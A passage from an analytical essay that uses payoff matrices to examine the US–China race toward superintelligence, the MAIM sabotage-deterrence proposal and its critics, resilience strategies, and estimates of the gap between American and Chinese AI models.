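The remaining possibility is that China doesn't attack because it thinks its chance of winning the race is good enough. In the worked example, an evenly matched side refrains from a strike with an even chance of success if the harm it would suffer from war exceeds 2 on the payoff scale, whereas a side with a 20% chance of winning refrains only if that harm exceeds 4.7. A side that puts its chance of winning above about 72% would not strike even if war did it no harm. Katzke and Futerman object that such a race would have to be dangerously close. Both countries would put nearly everything into speed, and the lead that was meant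 to give the United States time for safety work would disappear.

Overconfidence could help keep the peace in an AI race. Fearon describes how Russia refused to compromise with Japan before their war of 1904 because its leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. This disagreement helped cause the war. But if two governments each saw a 75% chance of winning an AI race, neither would attack the other's data centres. At least one of them would be wrong, and it would have to reconsider an attack when it discovered it was behind.

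## The case that the threat of sabotage prevents a race

A side that expects an attack if it races alone may decide not to race. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI based a strategy on this idea in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutually assured destruction (MAD).

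Hendrycks summarised the argument that month in a LessWrong post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*. A state that hurries to build superintelligence may lose control of it, which endangers everyone, or keep control of it, which puts every other state at its mercy. Either way, its rivals have a reason to stop the project. They could start by covertly interfering with training runs and go as far as physically damaging AI infrastructure. Since each power knows that a bid for dominance would provoke this, neither makes one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* adds that the threat of intervention alone could be enough.

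A "halt" under MAIM is narrower than a ban, because both countries keep developing and selling AI and hold back only from a bid for dominance. The clearest example of such a bid is an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. According to a reader's summary under Hendrycks's post, the paper considers an agreed moratorium unstable because either side could defect at any time. MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage instead of the trust that a moratorium would need.

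### Bid, threat and retreat

In the payoff matrix, both sides choose at the same time, but MAIM depends on them moving in turn. One side makes a bid, the other threatens sabotage, and the first then backs down or presses on.

Suppose the United States makes the bid, with the payoffs from the worked example at q = 0.1. An undisturbed bid is worth 5 to the United States and −13 to China. Let s again be the chance that sabotage works. If it does, the status quo returns, except that the United States has lost equipment and time worth 2. American retaliation lowers China's payoff by 1 whether or not the sabotage works. The 2 and the 1 are illustrative, like the other numbers.

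With s = 0.8, China expects 0.2 × (−13) − 1 = −3.6 from sabotage, which is better than −13, so it will carry out its threat. If the United States presses on, it expects 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, so it does better by backing down and keeping the status quo, which is worth 0. The United States can work this out in advance, so it never makes the bid.

The result depends on what each side believes. Before it bids, the United States must expect China to notice in time, since a secret bid faces no threat. China must believe that an American superintelligence would ruin it, and that sabotage would reduce its expected losses by more than any resulting war would add to them. When the United States decides whether to back down, it must believe that China is willing and able to carry out the sabotage. It must also believe that China would hold back in return, because if China kept racing, the United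 States would get −13 instead of 0. Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably accept limits on its own AI, and that if it didn't, Washington would be likely to escalate.

A threat can be worth carrying out and still fail to deter.

| Chance that sabotage works | China: accept the bid | China: sabotage | US: press on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −13 | −13.35 | 5 | The US bids and China lets it |
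| 50% | −13 | −7.5 | 1.5 | The US bids and China attacks |
| 80% | −13 | −3.6 | −0.6 | The US makes no bid |

China attacks if it sees more than about an 8% chance of success, but the United States gives up only if that chance is above about 71%. If the chance is between the two, the threat leads to the conflict it was meant to prevent. If China values defeat at −30 instead of −10, it attacks at anything above about 3%, but the American threshold does not change. Greater Chinese fear of defeat therefore makes the threat more credible but not more effective. The American threshold falls only if sabotage would do the United States more harm or the prize becomes smaller. If the United States valued a successful attack at −5 instead of −2, a 50% chance would be enough to deter it.

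The two governments may also disagree about s. If Beijing thinks its sabotage would work 80% of the time and Washington thinks it would work only 50% of the time, Washington bids and Beijing attacks.

### The matrix with a credible threat

Suppose both countries can make the same threat and carry it out with an 80% chance of success. Halting then means holding back and trying to sabotage a rival that races. Mutual racing is still worth −4 if neither country attacks once both are racing.

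| s = 0.8 | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 0, 0 | −3.6, −0.6 |
| **US races** | −0.6, −3.6 | −4, −4 |

Without the threat of sabotage, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a side would gain 5 by leaving a mutual halt. With the threat, it would lose 0.6. If its rival races, halting is also slightly better than racing, at −3.6 compared with −4, so the game becomes a harmony game. But if retaliation reduced the saboteur's payoff by more than 1.4, a side facing a racing rival would do better to race too than to halt and sabotage it, and the game would be a stag hunt.

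Even a weaker threat lowers the value of racing alone, from 5 to 1.5 when s is 0.5. The threat matters most to a government that thinks superintelligence is fairly safe. At q = 0.3, racing alone was already worth −5, so a mutual halt was stable without any threat.

### Prediction and recommendation

Delaney distinguishes two claims that people often conflate. "Descriptive MAIM" is the prediction that threats or acts of sabotage will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. "Normative MAIM" is the recommendation that people try to bring about a world in which the two countries increase their AI capabilities slowly and safely under a continuing threat of sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* defends both. The reader who promoted Hendrycks's post to LessWrong's curated list complained that the post presented things its authors wanted as inevitable.

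Delaney's estimates imply a 42% chance that Chinese attacks seriously delay American AI, and about a 25% chance that the United States then also backs down. The estimates leave out the case MAIM's supporters hope for, in which the threat works without anyone having to attack.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics who doubt that governments have the foresight to act. They point out that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rival AI projects and cyber commands routinely prepare attacks on a rival's technology. This is a good reason to expect some capacity for sabotage, but it doesn't show that the capacity is large enough to deter, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves report that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion.

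The threat may be weak for now because neither government sees an emergency. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks originally wrote only that the world was "already approaching" a MAIM dynamic.

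The recommendation could be right even if the prediction is wrong. Delaney compares a MAIM standoff that ends in nuclear war, one that ends in a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that China does not resist. Someone may accept some risk of war to get a long pause if they think AI is nearly impossible to control without one, but they may not if they think extra time would help little or if they dislike sharing the future with China.

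These preferences lead to opposite policies on data centres. A supporter of MAIM would put them in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. A supporter of American racing would harden them, spread training over many sites and promise severe retaliation. Delaney finds that both sides agree on research into verification and AI control, which would help in either case.

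### Whether sabotage could work

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, published objections in March 2025. One was that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI targets without nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that advanced AI depends on data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They describe security at most AI companies as lax, and the supply chains for the best hardware as fragile enough for a powerful state to block for months or years. A reader of Hendrycks's post objected that cyberattacks rarely disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that several companies run dozens of major sites between them. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, a saboteur could delay a rival's bid for advanced AI without hitting every site, but this answers the objection about numbers only if a delay is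 enough.

Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports that Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, causing regional outages. Iran later threatened a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates that belongs to the Stargate project, but did not strike it. These attacks show that a state can damage such buildings cheaply and is sometimes willing to. They are much weaker evidence that China could stop an American AI programme, because the buildings were close to Iran and far from the United States, and regional outages are much less severe than the shutdown of a national programme.

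A country that expected sabotage could bury or disperse its computers, but Hendrycks and Khoja think this would take so much time and effort that its AI would become less competitive. Delaney adds that a saboteur might make the military afraid to rely on a model by tampering with it, or merely by claiming to have done so.

Protection against sabotage weakens the threat, so MAIM requires states to limit their defences as well as their AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja ask states to avoid hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, and Hendrycks's post prioritises security against terrorists and insiders over security against superpowers. This is a lot to ask of the leading state, since weak security also makes theft easier.

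### Knowing when to act

A government can carry out its threat in time only if it knows how far its rival has got. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that reliable observation is harder than those who proposed MAIM acknowledge. Mazarr doubts that intelligence on AI progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. He and his RAND colleagues expected a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia.

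Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could cause mistaken attacks, but they blame the race itself. They argue that rivals unable to see each other's progress would be tempted to strike early even without MAIM, and they propose transparency and inspections to reduce that danger. They are right that the danger would exist without the doctrine, but they don't rule out that a standing threat makes it worse. A government that has promised to attack may feel more pressure to act on a bad guess.

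False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a threat works only if a side that holds back is left alone. In the worked example, a bid is worth −0.6 when s is 0.8. If the United States held back but still faced more than a 30% chance of losing the same 2 to mistaken sabotage, it would do better to bid.

A related objection is that nobody knows what should trigger an attack. *Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 analysis by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that the deterring side must communicate a clear red line and credibly commit to punishing the other for crossing it. Abecassis concludes that MAIM in its existing form does not meet these conditions. Delaney describes how a country could use "salami-slicing", adding computing power and lengthening training runs so gradually that no single step seems worth a war.

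Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line but argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise one. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Delaney makes the same point about Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Both examples show that vague threats can deter. But a country has little reason to move gradually towards an attack on the American grid, whereas AI companies have commercial reasons to automate a little more of their research each year.

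Abecassis also warns that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for states to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that if waiting for a recursion to begin left too little time to respond, states could agree on limits that apply earlier. Those limits would need more inspection because they would cover activity that looks more like ordinary AI research.

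### The temptation to sprint

If a country reaches superintelligence before it is attacked, it may be able to prevent the attack. Mazarr argues that this gives the faster side something like a veto over the other's threat, and a reason to hurry. Suppose a crash programme cuts the chance of successful sabotage from 80% to 50% but raises the chance of losing control from 10% to 15%. An undisturbed bid is then worth 2.5 instead of 5, and a bid under threat is worth 0.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.25. The United States would accept the extra danger, because a bid under threat was worth −0.6 without the crash programme.

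A slower recursion would make sprinting harder, so the estimate that recursion would take months to years partly answers this objection. But it is a weak answer if the country can hide the first months.

Rehman and his colleagues doubt that even a credible threat would deter a state. They argue that a state loses its programme whether it backs down or is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Abecassis similarly argues that sabotage would not harm a determined rival enough to deter it. In the model, these arguments would hold if the bidder lost only its bid in a successful attack. Pressing on would then be worth (1 − s) × 5, which is above 0 unless sabotage is certain to work.

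Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival races anyway. Gradually escalating sabotage would show the rival which methods alarm other states most and push it towards safer ones. The rival would also have to divert resources from research to protection. If it ignored every warning, other states would know its intentions and could justify stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state facing such a response would continue regardless of the consequences.

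This reply defends a weaker claim than the original one. The March 2025 paper described MAIM as a condition in which no power dared to try for dominance. By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja hoped that it would "forestall" destabilising development for some years, until states could move to a more verifiable arrangement. They also distinguished a minimal MAIM, which needs no treaty, from more stable forms with verification and enforcement. Their essay appears to be the latest detailed statement from anyone who proposed MAIM, and the dispute is still open. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), dated October, cites the paper and its critics simply as holding different views.

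### Before the attack or after it

MAIM is only partly like nuclear deterrence. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival has harmed anyone. That makes the sabotage a preventive strike, although Hendrycks and Khoja call it preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

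Waiting for certainty is more dangerous when the threat is a rival's superintelligence than when it is a nuclear attack. A government that is unsure whether a nuclear attack has begun can wait, because its submarines could still retaliate if the warning was real, but one that waits to be sure its rival is about to reach superintelligence may lose its only chance to act. Wildeford and Delaney also point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025) that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line.

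Hardened data centres weaken MAIM because they protect a possible bid for dominance, whereas hardened missile silos help keep the nuclear peace by preserving the ability to retaliate. Mazarr therefore says that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when stability came from each side's inability to launch a successful first strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja find the comparison unhelpful as a criticism because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, so it doesn't need forces that can survive an attack. They add that it doesn't depend on attribution either, since the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who was responsible. That is true of the risk, but it is hard to reconcile with their plan to use early sabotage as a message, because Washington learns nothing about what Beijing will tolerate if engineers mistake a disrupted training run for an ordinary fault.

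They also expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage once the stakes are clear, just as MAD became accepted though it would have sounded absurd in 1930. An exchange in September 2026 gave little sign of this change. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report on what the United States should do if China is about to develop AGI first. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, its lead author, former White House official Jacob Stokes, would begin with sabotage and cyberattacks and keep missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, a reply in Chinese state media, compared talk of force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism and warned of war between nuclear powers.

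Beijing could denounce such a threat in public and still take it seriously in private. But MAIM requires restraint on both sides, and the threat as TechRadar describes it would only stop China from developing advanced AI first. The United States would offer no restraint in return, so a Chinese government that backed down would have to expect the −13 payoff for halting alone.

### Restraint and resilience instead

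Recent American proposals mostly aim to prevent sabotage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a national strategy to deter attacks on American AI, with responses that include economic sanctions and diplomatic penalties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 version of the idea, in which credible threats to retaliate for attacks on AI infrastructure allow rival AI powers to live in relative peace. In the worked example, the threatened retaliation would have to reduce China's payoff by more than 10.4 to deter sabotage that had an 80% chance of success. Sanctions might discourage theft and minor sabotage in ordinary times, but a government that believed its independence was at stake would probably go ahead despite them.

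Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack. Mueller was one of MAIM's original critics at RAND. Others have tried to build on MAIM. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, for example, combines it with earlier plans for centralised international control.

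Mazarr develops the fullest alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and would cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would improve its intelligence on AI progress and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Above all, it would harden, disperse and duplicate its AI systems and prepare the rest of society for accidents and attacks.

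He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and suggests that the United States also show restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities. Foreign governments may fear that Washington would use a decisive advantage to threaten their countries' survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling." Restraint today can make trampling seem less likely, but it doesn't solve the commitment problem.

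Resilience would also protect a bid for dominance. With s close to 0 in the worked example, China has no useful threat and the United States again gains 5 by racing alone. Mazarr can accept this because he doubts that one country could leap ahead to dominance. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, with years between a discovery and its practical use. A country that fell somewhat behind would then have time to recover and little reason to start a war. If he is wrong and one side can leap ahead, his strategy would leave the other side facing hardened targets, with only a promise to protect it.

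## The case that there is no single winner

In most of the models so far, the first side to reach superintelligence wins and the contest ends. Some researchers doubt that any single advance will decide the contest. They expect AI to improve in many steps, to spread quickly between countries, and to change armies and economies only as fast as people can put it to use. If they are right, the worked example's payoffs of 10 for winning and −10 for losing are both too extreme.

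### From a lead to a decisive advantage

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe AI progress as a series of capability levels. People who favour racing seem to assume that some level will give the state that reaches it a decisive advantage over any state one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the advantage might instead depend on how many levels separate the two states. A state at level 30 could perhaps dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

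A lead that long would be hard to build. Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so the follower may catch up more easily than the leader can advance. The follower can also train its model on the answers of the leader's model, a method called distillation, or steal the leader's model. On one influential cybersecurity scale, only the fifth and highest level would keep out the most capable state hackers, and most estimates put AI companies at level two or three.

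Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect sabotage, or even missile strikes, to stop a leader from pulling away. This is a reason to doubt that anyone will dominate, but it isn't reassuring, because the gain from winning would stay small only if the two sides fought over it.

A country with a large lead in software would still have to turn it into military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that AI would quickly produce military dominance. On this view, strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast AI could help make them.

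The winner would not be safe even if its AI did what it was told. Besides misuse and preventive war, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of institutions breaking down under rapid disruption and of competition pushing people to gradually hand over power to AI. To avoid these dangers, the winner would have to use its AI less freely than the phrase "winner-take-all" suggests.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a payoff matrix for a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual halting 3, mutual racing 2 and halting alone 0. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

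With these numbers, however, racing is never worse than halting. It is equally good if the rival halts and better by 1 if the rival races, so a government with any doubt about its rival would race. The argument works only if racing alone is worth less than a mutual halt. If it were worth 2.5, a government would halt if it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that readers should take only the order of their numbers seriously. They also say that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, which would justify a lower value for racing alone.

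They also argue that racing makes the rival more likely to race. In July 2025 they denied that a race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies still published many of their best models. If they were right, an American effort to beat a Chinese programme could cause China to start one.

### Nuclear retaliation after AGI

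In September 2025, RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers that disagree about how AGI would affect relations between states. One contributor is James Fearon, whose earlier model showed how a sudden shift in power can cause a war. He now argues that AGI is unlikely to produce such a shift between nuclear powers, even if the term includes superintelligence.

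AGI would cancel nuclear deterrence only if it enabled either a strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation. Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably calculate the chance of success, because the information needed doesn't exist.

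The other side would also respond. Fearon argues that a state threatened by the sensors and interceptors Aschenbrenner expects could add decoys or hide weapons on the seabed. A colleague of his suggests that if missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, they could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the forces that hunt them. A state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory in advance.

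Fearon uses North Korea to show that economic size matters little once a country has nuclear weapons. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it fairly secure against invasion. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a richer one. Economic growth from AGI would therefore not enable either the United States or China to conquer the other.

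His argument is more convincing about conquest than about lesser losses. He accepts that AGI could help a country seize territory that its rival considers less than vital, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. If only one side could disable the other's military networks, that could also matter a great deal in the short run. Countermeasures take time, so a very sudden jump in AI would be harder to respond to than a gradual one. Countermeasures can also create new dangers, including a nuclear arms race.

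The worst effects Fearon expects from AGI are that it could help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, and spread propaganda that makes societies harder to govern. Both powers would suffer from these effects whichever developed AGI first, so they have a common interest in preventing them.

### A smaller prize in the matrix

Suppose that in the worked example winning is worth 3 instead of 10, and losing is worth −3 instead of −10. Loss of control is still worth −40, with a 10% chance that the winner's AI escapes. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 4 = −1.3, and halting alone is worth 0.9 × (−3) − 4 = −6.7. Mutual racing is still worth −4. The US payoff comes first in each cell.

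| Prize of ±3 | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 0, 0 | −6.7, −1.3 |
| **US races** | −1.3, −6.7 | −4, −4 |

The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt without any increase in the danger. The threshold for a stable halt falls from 20% to 3/43, or about 7%. Each side still needs to be fairly confident that its rival will halt, because halting is the better choice only if the chance of that is above about 68%.

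The trailing side also has less reason to attack. With a 20% chance of winning, it now values the race at −5.6 instead of −9.4. Before war losses are subtracted, its gain from a successful strike depends on what the strike does.

| What a successful strike does | Prize of ±10 | Prize of ±3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the race for both sides | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| Brings the two sides level | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Leaves the attacker to build alone | 14.4 | 4.3 |

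The gain from ending the race falls the least, because 4 of the 5.6 comes from the danger of losing control, which the smaller prize doesn't reduce. The leader faces the same danger. With an 80% chance of winning, it valued the race at 1.4 when the prize was larger, but now values it at −2.4. It would now prefer to stop too, so the trailing side might get what it wanted by proposing a halt instead of launching missiles.

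In these figures, the prize shrinks while the disaster stays the same size, but Katzke and Futerman argued that a greater prize brings a greater danger. If the disaster shrank in proportion, from −40 to −12, the threshold would return to 20% and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would then lose only 1.2 if both raced, and the trailing side would gain only 2.8 by ending the race. If AI is less powerful in every respect, a halt is no easier to keep, but breaking it matters less and war is harder to justify.

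### How far ahead the leader is

Recent measurements of AI models suggest that leads are short, though estimates of their length vary. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single capabilities index. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

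Epoch also compares closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison gives a rough idea of how quickly capabilities spread. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January. That was a gap of 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies with the task, and was about seven months on one test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which involves reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

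Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes an even smaller gap between the best American and Chinese models, one that has almost completely closed. According to Business Today (2026), the report found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that the top American model was ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. These changes in the lead conflict with Epoch's finding that the frontier has always been American.

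The difference probably comes from what each measures. Fortune (2026) reports that Stanford's comparison uses Arena scores, which come from people choosing between two models' answers. The scores work like chess ratings. If the top score is about 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which means people would prefer the leading model's answer about 56% of the time. Two models can be nearly equal in ordinary conversation while one is much better at the hard research or engineering problems that would matter most in a race.

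Even a single index can give different answers. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used data from 17 June 2026 and found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched an American model released 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model scored 60. The 3.4 months measure how long China took to match an earlier American model, not how long it would take to reach the current frontier. Companies also release models at irregular intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that comparing a trailing model with the next frontier model above or below it will over- or underestimate the gap, and prefers to fit smooth curves to both countries' results.

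Practical use gives some evidence that capabilities spread quickly. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. By contrast, they thought DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that caused a stir in January 2025, had done no economically valuable work.

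The two countries also lead in different areas. The United States builds the top models, but Fortune reports that China installs more industrial robots and produces more patents and publications. This matters if Fearon is right that the most important military effects of AGI may depend on who uses it best to improve weapons production. China's advantage in factories might then offset an American lead of several months in software.

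These figures show that a rival has usually been months behind, whereas the two armies in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison were 20 or 30 years apart in technology. The figures don't measure military power, and they all depend on which models researchers can test. Whether a lead of months would be decisive depends on how fast AI is improving at the time.

### If AI speeds up its own development

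A lead of four months could become much more valuable if AI systems took over AI research. Suppose a new generation of AI takes a year to develop and the leader is four months, or a third of a generation, ahead. If each generation takes 30% less time than the one before, the leader will be almost two generations ahead after three years, although its rival is still only four months behind. If each generation instead takes 20% longer than the one before, the lead will shrink to less than a quarter of a generation over the same period.

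Which of these is closer to the truth depends on whether AI gets better at AI research faster than the remaining problems get harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave this open. Diminishing returns to computing power and data point towards the slower path. But better AI could find more efficient ways to train its successor, and those gains might not run into the same limits, at least for a while. The past gap between American and Chinese models is weak evidence about the future gap, because it comes mostly from years when people did nearly all the research.

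Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that even very rapid self-improvement might not produce a winner, because a decisive advantage requires someone to stay in control of the AI. In the worked example, the chance of losing control would rise along with the value of a controlled win. The added risk lowers the expected prize only for a government that takes the danger seriously. A government confident of keeping control would see a larger prize and hurry to get it.

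A leader would also need to do something decisive with its software before the rival caught up. In Fearon's account, even a brilliant design for a drone swarm would have to pass through factories, training and thousands of disputed decisions before an army could use it. Mueller expects countries to need more than a few years to build AGI into their economies and armed forces. These delays would protect a rival four months behind from new weapons that take years to build. They would protect it less from cyberattacks, which might require little new equipment.

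The spread of AI also limits what sabotage can achieve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips don't depend on any one data centre, and that developers may eventually be able to train advanced models without huge sites. Threats of sabotage might then delay superintelligence for some years, but not permanently.

### Whether faster development would be safer

If nobody is likely to win outright, the main danger may be that governments misjudge each other. Sarah Kreps argues that this makes a long approach to AGI more dangerous than its arrival. In what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", each government knows that something important is coming but can't tell how far the other has got or what it intends. She points to the repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962, when each was deeply uncertain about the other.

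Kreps thinks AGI itself could reduce this uncertainty. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and if both sides' forecasts were similar, the two governments would be less likely to blunder into a war. She therefore suggests that faster development could improve stability by shortening the dangerous period.

Her argument depends on the assumption that both governments can see each other's progress through test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability. But she describes transparency as a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. A fast race is likely to make secrecy more tempting. If it does, each government will have less time to correct its mistakes and no better information.

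Miles Brundage also expects no country to be far ahead, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion in the same volume. He thinks rivals will stay close behind the United States because American companies can't yet stop sophisticated states from stealing their work. He expects the rivals to be limited mainly by their computing power. He thinks a close race encourages everyone to neglect safety, and notes that some companies once held models back for many months before release, whereas outside testing now lasts days or weeks. Three leading companies also have safety policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do.

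Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems respond to each other faster than people can intervene, much as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. Such a war could start even if neither side wanted it or expected to gain from it.

Kreps and Brundage also disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive. Writing in 2025, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage's forecast is closer to correct, the ambiguous period is already short, and shortening it further would gain little.

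### Striking over a prize that isn't there

A small prize for winning the race prevents war only if governments know it is small. Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than what AGI can do. The payoffs in the matrix are the values a government expects, which may be wrong.

Suppose the true prize is ±3, but the trailing side believes it is ±10. It has a 20% chance of winning the race and a 50% chance that a strike would succeed, and it expects war to lower its payoff by 4. At the true prize, a strike that ended the race would bring an expected gain of 2.8, which is less than the loss from war, so the trailing side should hold back. But it attacks because the prize it believes in raises the expected gain to 4.7. The leading side might know that it could never dominate anyone and still be unable to prove this in time.

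The same mistake could keep the race going. If both governments overestimate the prize, each will see racing as its dominant strategy, even though the true payoffs would allow a stable halt. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons can be correct and still fail to prevent either outcome if leaders don't believe it.

Mueller doubts that a mistaken belief would usually be enough to start a war. Governments have often hated and feared each other without fighting, and leaders tend to avoid risks they know are large. China might also prefer to let the United States do the expensive early research and then copy it. An attack would then destroy the work China hoped to copy. But he worries more about limited or deniable attacks, which seem to take few resources and carry little risk.

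He advises the United States not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI while it is ahead and its rival is insecure. He admits that Washington has little control over such claims, because AI companies speak more loudly and have a strong financial reason to promise dramatic results. He also recommends talks with Beijing, and defences that make an attack less likely to succeed but do not threaten China.

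Frelinger and Mueller developed the defensive part of this advice in their April 2026 AGI Rideout strategy. They consider the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage dangerous in itself because it drives an all-out race. To prepare for whatever happens, they propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options as possible afterwards, not to win the race or limit its speed.

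This strategy could work even if China overestimates the prize. If resilience cut the chance of a successful strike from 50% to 20%, a trailing side that believed the prize was ±10 would attack only if it expected war to lower its payoff by less than 1.9, compared with 4.7 before. Countermeasures would also make defeat less damaging for the United States, giving it less reason to strike if it fell behind. But the strategy does not slow development, so it does little to reduce the 10% chance of losing control.

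Resilience to AI accidents might even decide which country comes out ahead. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) considers a world in which such accidents are routine, and argues that small advantages in coping with them could compound into a decisive competitive edge. If so, the country that gains most from AI need not be the first to build the most powerful system, and a government that cuts safety to save a few months could be giving up the more lasting advantage.

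## What past weapons programmes and simulated AI races show

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival close to building superintelligence. The nearest precedents are the times when several governments discussed destroying an enemy's nuclear programme as it approached its first bomb. The United States twice decided against attacking a large rival. Israel attacked smaller rivals, and the United States joined it in 2025.

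### American restraint towards the Soviet Union and China

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build one. A Soviet bomb would expose American cities to nuclear attack and make it riskier for the United States to threaten nuclear war in defence of Western Europe. Some people wanted to confront the Soviet Union while the American monopoly lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening Moscow with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, favoured an early attack.

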